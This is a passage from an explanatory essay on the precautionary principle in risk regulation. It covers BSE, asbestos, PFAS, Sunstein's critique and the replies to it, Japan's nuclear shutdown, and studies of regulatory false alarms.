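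It also leaves out deaths, which were the main reason to worry. If ministers had expected the slaughter of the herd to prevent 100,000 deaths, and had valued each at £1 million, the slaughter would have been worth its cost at a probability of 12–15%. Including the actual toll of 178 deaths would hardly have changed the calculation. Whether an expensive measure is justified can depend almost entirely on the worst case, which is usually what people know least about.

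### Finding the evidence

The calculation is of little use if nobody is looking for the harm. The European Environment Agency drew twelve lessons from its case studies, several of which are direct answers to "no evidence" claims.

One requirement is to monitor health and the environment over the long term and to investigate early warnings. The British agriculture ministry relied on the assumption that cows did not pass BSE to their calves, but research on the question began only in 1989, and it eventually showed that they did. Researchers did not start testing whether cattle could catch BSE from feed infected with scrapie until 1996, ten years after vets identified BSE.

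Monitoring can also fail because of blind spots, which the agency advises regulators to search for. A satellite programme detected severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, but the scientists in charge set the readings aside as suspect. Other researchers confirmed the ozone hole in 1985, essentially by accident, while working on something else. Blind spots also arise when the wrong specialists assess a product. Experts on engines and air pollution assessed the petrol additive MTBE, which seemed a simple way to replace lead. They largely disregarded available information that it would persist in water and make the water taste and smell bad.

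The agency also recommends using the knowledge of workers, users and neighbours. Slaughterhouse workers apparently knew that the rules on infected cattle organs were failing, but senior officials and their advisers did not. Such knowledge also needs checking, since asbestos workers who cited healthy pensioners as evidence of safety were badly wrong.

Regulators also need independence from the interests they regulate. Richard Southwood, who chaired the first expert committee on BSE, later explained why in 1988 it had not proposed banning all cattle brains from food. "We felt it was a no-goer," he said, because the ministry already considered the committee's proposals "pretty revolutionary". People who took the committee's report as purely scientific advice could not have known that it had allowed for what the ministry would accept. The government later set up a separate Food Standards Agency,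 partly because it recognised that one ministry could not both promote farming and protect consumers.

Finally, the agency advises acting on reasonable grounds for concern instead of always waiting for more research. Research can increase uncertainty as well as reduce it, as when Canadian researchers added more biological data to a model of fish populations and its predictions became less certain. In 1969 the Swann committee, a group of British experts on antibiotics in farming, recommended restrictions despite gaps in the evidence, and wrote that "the cry for more research" should not hold them up. Officials later weakened the committee's recommendations, and an EU ban on several of the antibiotics used to make farm animals grow faster came only in 1999.

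### The principle in law

Pfizer made virginiamycin, one of the banned antibiotics, and its challenge to the ban led to one of the most important EU judgments on precaution, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health. The Court of First Instance held that a purely hypothetical risk, based on conjecture without scientific support, cannot justify a precautionary measure. But it also held that authorities need not wait for harm to occur, and that they may depart from their scientists' advice if they give scientific reasons. The court found enough evidence that resistance could pass from animals to humans and upheld the ban. A company therefore cannot defeat a precautionary measure in the EU merely by showing that nobody has yet proved harm.

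The year before, in 2001, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had upheld France's ban on asbestos. Canada, a major exporter, had challenged the ban, arguing that workers could use asbestos safely under proper controls. According to the European Environment Agency, the Appellate Body concluded that France could not rely on "controlled use" to protect workers in real conditions. By then the harm from asbestos was beyond serious dispute, so the case was about preventing a known risk. But the ruling rejected the industry's decades-old argument that better working conditions had solved the problem.

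The European Commission explains that WTO rules on food safety let a country restrict a product provisionally when the science is insufficient, but the country must seek more information and review the measure within a reasonable time. The EU lost a dispute over hormone-treated beef in 1998 because its ban did not rest on an adequate risk assessment.

The EU is now considering a much broader precautionary measure that would restrict PFAS, a group of more than 10,000 synthetic chemicals used in products from waterproof clothing to semiconductors. Scientists have strong evidence of harm from a few of them and very little data on most. In January 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed restricting the whole group. They argued that the chemicals, or the substances they break down into, last so long that exposure will keep rising and will be very hard to reverse. The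 European Environment Agency recommended the same reasoning from persistence for dealing with ignorance.

Companies and other organisations sent thousands of comments. The European Chemicals Agency published a revised proposal in August 2025, with options for some industries to keep using PFAS if they control their emissions. It aimed to finish its scientific evaluation by the end of 2026. The Commission must then draft the restriction and the member states must vote on it, so on that timetable the restriction cannot take effect before 2027.

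## Does the principle give usable advice, and how often is precaution mistaken?

### Sunstein's argument

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle is incoherent. He developed the argument in two earlier articles, *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) and *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He interprets the strong version as requiring regulation of anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the rules. On his reading, the risk needs only minimal scientific plausibility.

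On this reading, the strong version forbids any step that might cause serious harm. Both regulating a product and leaving it alone might cause serious harm, so the strong version forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. Sunstein's complaint is that the principle "leads in no direction at all", whereas other critics complain that it makes governments too cautious.

One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In 2001 the US government was deciding whether to lower the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. On the worst-case estimate, more than 100 people a year were dying under the old limit, so the strong version seems to require the new one. But the new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. Regulatory costs can make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Some researchers estimate that every $7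 million of these costs leads to one death, which means the new limit could kill nearly 30 people a year. Other estimates, of $15 million and $50 million per death, would give 13 and four. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also worried that the cost would force small water companies to close, leaving people to dig wells with even more arsenic in them. Because the new limit might also cause deaths, the strong version forbids it as well as the old one.

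Sunstein argues only that the new limit might do some harm, not that it would do more harm than good, because the possibility of harm is all that the strong version requires as he defines it. His argument works well against expensive measures and much less well against cheap ones. Britain could have spent £1.5 million on removing cattle with BSE, for example, which is less than the spending associated with a single death even on the $7 million estimate. Side effects paralyse only a regulator who ignores their size and likelihood, even if Sunstein is right that they are "the rule, not the exception".

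### Why the principle seems to help

Sunstein thinks many people find the principle useful, even if it forbids everything, because they notice only some of the risks. He attributes this to five habits of mind. One is availability, the tendency to judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, which is why people worry more about air travel than about heat waves. Another is probability neglect, which means focusing on how bad an outcome would be and forgetting how unlikely it is. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, residents took precautions that included extra driving, and some of these probably increased their danger.

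Loss aversion makes people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. They may therefore fear harm from genetically modified crops more than they regret missing out on cheaper or more nutritious food. Many also believe that nature is benign, so they distrust new technologies and overlook natural hazards. People also neglect the side effects of regulation, for example by opposing nuclear power without asking what will replace it.

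Clarke (2010) suggests in *Cognitive bias and the precautionary principle* that these habits could also distort the cost-benefit analysis that Sunstein prefers. A formal analysis makes officials list the consequences of each option, but they can still leave out the ones they haven't thought of. The habits can also make governments too relaxed. Sunstein accepts that officials may neglect distant harms and that people are often unrealistically optimistic, so the principle might sometimes be a useful corrective.

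### What Sunstein would do instead

Sunstein accepts the weak version of the principle, which he calls "unobjectionable and important" but also a truism. He thinks it is needed mainly against people who demand certainty before acting. There have been many such people, including Robert Kehoe in the dispute over leaded petrol. Even if the weak version is a truism, it is worth writing into law because influential people rejected it for 40 years.

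Sunstein recommends cost-benefit analysis for most risks. He also favours "libertarian paternalism", which means steering people towards safer choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise, for instance by making the safer option the default. For the worst risks, *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), a chapter of his *Laws of Fear*, proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle. If a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability, regulators might do best to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

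He has since refined this idea several times. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argued that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. In *Maximin* (2020), he called the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but found it attractive in a few situations, including when probabilities are unknown.

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) explains when maximin makes sense if probabilities are unknown. Suppose one option has a best outcome worth 10 and a worst worth −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is less bad. Sunstein thinks this is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if that difference hardly matters and the one between 10 and 15 does. He also warns that a society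 facing many possible catastrophes could spend everything on eliminating one of them and have nothing left for dangers that are 90% likely. Still, when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent, he now supports strong protective measures against dangers such as pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence, even if that means taking too many precautions.

### Replies to Sunstein

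Mandel and Gathii (2006), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, agree that Sunstein's criticism has merit, but argue that his proposals neither solve the problems of cost-benefit analysis nor bring social values into decisions properly. Cost-benefit analysis normally needs probabilities, and people usually invoke the precautionary principle when they have none. Sunstein (2024) offers a partial answer to this problem, arguing that if a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it whatever the probabilities are. But he concedes that this method gives no answer when the costs and benefits of a technology could each be anything from zero to $900 billion.

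In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the cases in which avoiding the worst outcome is clearly rational. He imagined a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. One gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the other gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose the second. Adapting conditions from John Rawls, Gardiner recommends maximin (choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome) when there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they give up by avoiding it. The threat must also be realistic.

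Sunstein replies that under these conditions the advice is close to trivial, because real precautions are rarely so cheap. Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions because the costs of cutting emissions were manageable, but Sunstein thinks eliminating the worst case would cause real poverty and unemployment. So they disagree mainly about what precaution costs, which economists can study. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) suggests a less restrictive approach, in which people give extra weight to worse outcomes even when they know the probabilities. A regulator could then be cautious while knowing something about the odds and still considering outcomes other than the worst.

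Noah Sachs, a law professor, defended the strong version of the principle in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). He understands it mainly as a rule about who must do the research. A company must investigate and justify the risks it creates but need not eliminate them, and regulators may consider trade-offs. American law already treats medicines and pesticides this way, and regulators approve many of both, so shifting the burden of proof evidently does not paralyse them. It does cause delay, and patients may die waiting for a good drug. But as Sunstein observed, "everything depends on what those with the burden of proof must show". A company can show that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but never that the drug is harmless. Sachs therefore defends a milder rule than the one Sunstein attacked.

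The philosopher of science Daniel Steel answers the charge of incoherence most directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He rejects the common suggestion that regulators need only set a minimum level of evidence, because the principle would still both require and forbid a measure whenever the evidence for its side effects also reached that level. He also rejects judging a measure only against the danger it is meant to prevent. Doctors who give antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection, for example, would be wrong to ignore the resistant bacteria they may be breeding.

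Steel responds by making proportionality more precise and requiring consistency. A regulator must apply the same standard to the remedy as to the hazard, and may adopt only a remedy that passes. If several pass, the regulator should prefer the least costly. In the arsenic case, officials who act on the mere possibility of deaths could not adopt the new limit, since it might cause deaths too. Officials who require good evidence could adopt it if the evidence against arsenic was good and the evidence of harm from costs and wells was weak. Officials could also change the measure, for example by paying for small water companies' filters so that nobody has to dig a well.

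Regulators can still choose different standards of evidence and reach opposite decisions. But each would have to apply its chosen standard to both the risks of regulating and the risks of not regulating, which Sunstein says supporters of precaution fail to do.

### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

Sunstein often cites nuclear power as a case in which precaution creates a countervailing risk, because a country that gives it up will probably burn more fossil fuel. Japan shut down all its reactors in stages after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the consequences in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). Electricity prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power, by as much as 38%. They found that higher prices led people to use less electricity, and that more people then died in very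 cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population, and concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident.

This is good evidence that a precaution can kill, but the comparison with the accident doesn't show that the shutdown was a mistake. Closing the other reactors could only prevent another accident, so the extra deaths should be compared with the deaths another accident would cause, multiplied by its probability. However, the estimate covers only the effect of prices in cold weather, not deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution. The government might have prevented some of the deaths without restarting a reactor by helping people pay for heating.

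### The 88 alleged false alarms

Critics also fear that precaution will lead governments to act against many dangers that do not exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tested this by collecting 88 cases that critics had presented as false alarms. Hansen and Tickner returned to the cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the 2013 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*.

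They count a case as a regulatory false positive only if authorities acted against a suspected risk, such as with a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. The phrase comes from a scale used in climate science, where high confidence begins at 67%. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Category | Cases | Why it belongs there | Example |
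|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence indicates a real danger | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No government took measures | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | Critics considered only one of several dangers | Hair dyes |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | A measure against one risk may create another | Nitrites in meat |
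| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Both conditions are met | Saccharin |

Of the four, the American vaccination campaign against swine flu caused the most deaths. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain that resembled the influenza of 1918–19, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, at a cost of $135 million. The feared epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by December. Officials then suspended the campaign because vaccinated people were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, at least five times as often as others.

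The forecast was wrong, but the decision to prepare was reasonable. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent a loss of that size, spending $135 million was worthwhile as long as the probability of a pandemic was above about 3.5%, and scientists knew of no new strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. Making the vaccine and storing it might have been a better plan. One adviser suggested this, but the advisory committee never properly discussed it. The head of the Center for Disease Control feared that an epidemic would spread faster than health workers could distribute the doses.

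Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, had to carry a cancer warning in the United States from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats does not appear to operate in humans. In 1968 the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission to irradiate canned bacon, a treatment that kills bacteria, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. A World Health Organization review found irradiated food safe in 1981, and the US agency began to approve more uses in 1983. In the fourth case, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because it expected a crop disease, Southern corn leaf blight, to destroy much of the harvest again. The disease did little damage, probably because of the weather. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved restrictions on a product.

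Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is "misplaced", but their own categories do not support such a broad conclusion. Alarms that never lead to regulation can still do harm, as when British parents refused the MMR vaccine. Their definition of a false positive excludes risk trade-offs, which are the problem Sunstein describes.

The nitrite case suggests that regulators can manage a trade-off. Nitrites in cured meat prevent botulism but can react to form substances that cause cancer. In 1978 American officials decided against a ban. They instead required less nitrite and the addition of a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical that blocks that reaction. Within about 20 years the nitrite left in cured meat had fallen to a fifth of its former level, and the meat was still protected against botulism.

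Some of the classifications are also doubtful. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the original study labelled risks "real" without demonstrated harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The 2013 list classes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe. It also classes BSE and variant CJD as unresolved, despite the deaths in Britain. Reclassifying monosodium glutamate might add to the false alarms, and reclassifying BSE and variant CJD would add to the real risks.

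### Mobile phones and brain cancer

Hansen and Tickner left mobile phones undecided because most studies had followed users for less than ten years, which is short for a slow-growing cancer. Researchers have since studied longer use. In 2024 Karipidis and colleagues published a review for the World Health Organization, *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk in the general and working population*. Across the studies they combined, mobile phone users had 1.01 times the risk of glioma, the main type of malignant brain tumour (confidence interval 0.89 to 1.13). The risk did not rise with years since first use or total call time. The reviewers had moderate certainty that phones do not increase the risk of brain tumours.

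The animal evidence is less reassuring. A second review for the organisation, by Mevissen and colleagues in 2025, found strong evidence that radio waves cause gliomas in male rats. But rats can develop a cancer by a mechanism that does not apply to people, as they did with saccharin. The human studies are also large enough to make a substantial effect unlikely.

It is now reasonable to say that the human evidence passes Hansen and Tickner's 67% threshold. That would not make mobile phones a regulatory false positive everywhere, because most governments set exposure limits to prevent heating of the body, not cancer. France might qualify, since in 2010 it banned advertisements promoting mobile phones to children under 14. Elsewhere the case would mostly move from "the jury is still out" to "unregulated alarm", which would not change the number of false positives.

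### Why the cases do not give an error rate

The four false positives are 4.5% of the 88 cases, but 12.5% of the 32 that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real risks or false positives. If all the undecided cases turned out to be false positives, the total would be 36 out of 88, or 41%. None of these percentages shows how often precaution is mistaken, because the 88 cases are not a random sample of precautionary measures. Most came from a few books by critics, who chose examples that would persuade readers.

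Some false positives may also never come to light. A harmful product that stays on sale eventually makes people ill, but if a government bans a harmless one, researchers may lose interest in it and never discover the mistake. Of the two product restrictions among Hansen and Tickner's cases, saccharin's warning label stayed for 23 years, and the World Health Organization's review of irradiated food came 13 years after permission for irradiated bacon was withdrawn. These delays cast doubt on their suggestion that over-regulation "can be quickly caught".

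The first volume of *Late lessons* has the opposite bias. Its editors looked for false positives and asked industry representatives for examples, but received none they considered suitable. All 14 case studies were therefore of governments that had failed to act on a real danger. The cases show how such failures happen, but they are not evidence that most early warnings are right.

Blair, Saracci and colleagues (2009), in *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives*, made a similar point about medical research. Other scientists had used a few examples to argue that studies of disease in populations are especially prone to false alarms. Blair and colleagues compared this to calling a coin biased after seeing only the tosses that came up heads. They also described how a common error, misclassifying who was exposed to a hazard, hides real risks. Suppose a workplace hazard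 raises the risk of lung cancer by 50% and a fifth of workers are exposed to it. If researchers misclassify a fifth of the exposed workers and a fifth of the others, they will observe an increase of only about 20%, which they could easily dismiss as chance. To estimate how often precaution is mistaken, researchers would have to list warnings before the outcomes were known, then track what governments did and what later evidence showed.

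In *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), Jonathan Wiener and others used a random sample to compare American and European regulation. They drew 100 risks at random from a list of nearly 3,000 and scored which side regulated each one more strictly, for each year from 1970 to 2004. On average they found no significant difference, although Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990. Europe was more cautious about some risks, such as hormones in beef, and the United States about others, such as BSE in beef and donated blood. The EU has written the precautionary principle into its treaties and the United States has never officially adopted it as a general rule, so the principle's legal status seems to be a poor guide to how cautious a government is overall. The scores measure only strictness, so they cannot show which side made fewer mistakes.
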